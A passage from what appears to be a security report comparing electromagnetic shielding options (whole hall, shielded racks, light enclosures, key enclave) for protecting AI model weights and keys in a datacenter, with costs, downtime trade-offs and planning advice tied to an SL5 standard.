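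Downtime could cost more than construction. If the operator writes off the hardware over four years, each week of lost operation wastes about $5.3 million, so six lost weeks would cost as much as the whole-hall shield in the example. Technicians can do much of the testing while the machines run, but moving racks to reach a damaged seam would be expensive.

Whole-hall shielding makes daily repairs easier, since technicians can open any server without opening the shield. The SL5 draft already requires entrances with two interlocking doors. If both doors were shielded, one could always stay closed. With shielded racks, every repair opens a shield, but only around one rack. The operator can first move that rack's work elsewhere and clear the weights and keys from its memory.

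#### Which secrets each option covers

The options also protect against different attackers.

| Option | Well protected | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | Weights, code and adapters, against a radio receiver outside | Keys and short recipes, against malware; anything within range of a receiver inside the hall |
| Shielded racks | The same secrets, even against a receiver elsewhere in the hall | Keys and short recipes, against malware; anything on screens or workstations outside the racks |
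| Light enclosures | The full weights of a large model | Keys at once, code within hours and adapters in about a day, against malware |
| Key enclave only | Keys that never leave the enclave | Everything in the hall, apart from the protection that distance provides |

The difference between shielding the hall and shielding the racks matters to an operator worried about insiders. A technician could leave a small receiver under the floor and collect it months later. Shielding the walls wouldn't prevent this, because the receiver would be inside the shield with the servers.

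An operator can protect some racks more than others. Suppose 16 of the 278 racks run confidential research models and the company's most valuable adapters. Shielding those 16 and filtering their power would cost about $1.2 million at the assumed prices, roughly a seventeenth of the cost of doing so for all 278. The other racks could have light enclosures. This follows the government's practice of protecting equipment according to what it handles. The operator would have to keep staff from gradually moving sensitive jobs to ordinary racks.

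For a new site, the cheapest order is probably to secure enough land, measure the building's attenuation, build the key enclave, and then add enclosures where the measurements or the work justify them. An operator in a city can't buy 100 meters of distance, so it would need stronger shielding much earlier.

Operators have to decide how much protection to give the hall before a model is valuable enough to need SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to let AI developers reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so. It warns that operators can't add facility construction at short notice. They could add light enclosures to a hall later, but only if the builders leave space between the groups of racks. Full shielding is harder to add, because the racks, pipes and cables would already be in the way. Reserving that space and bringing the pipes and cables through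 a few accessible openings would cost little during construction, and would let the operator postpone the expensive work.
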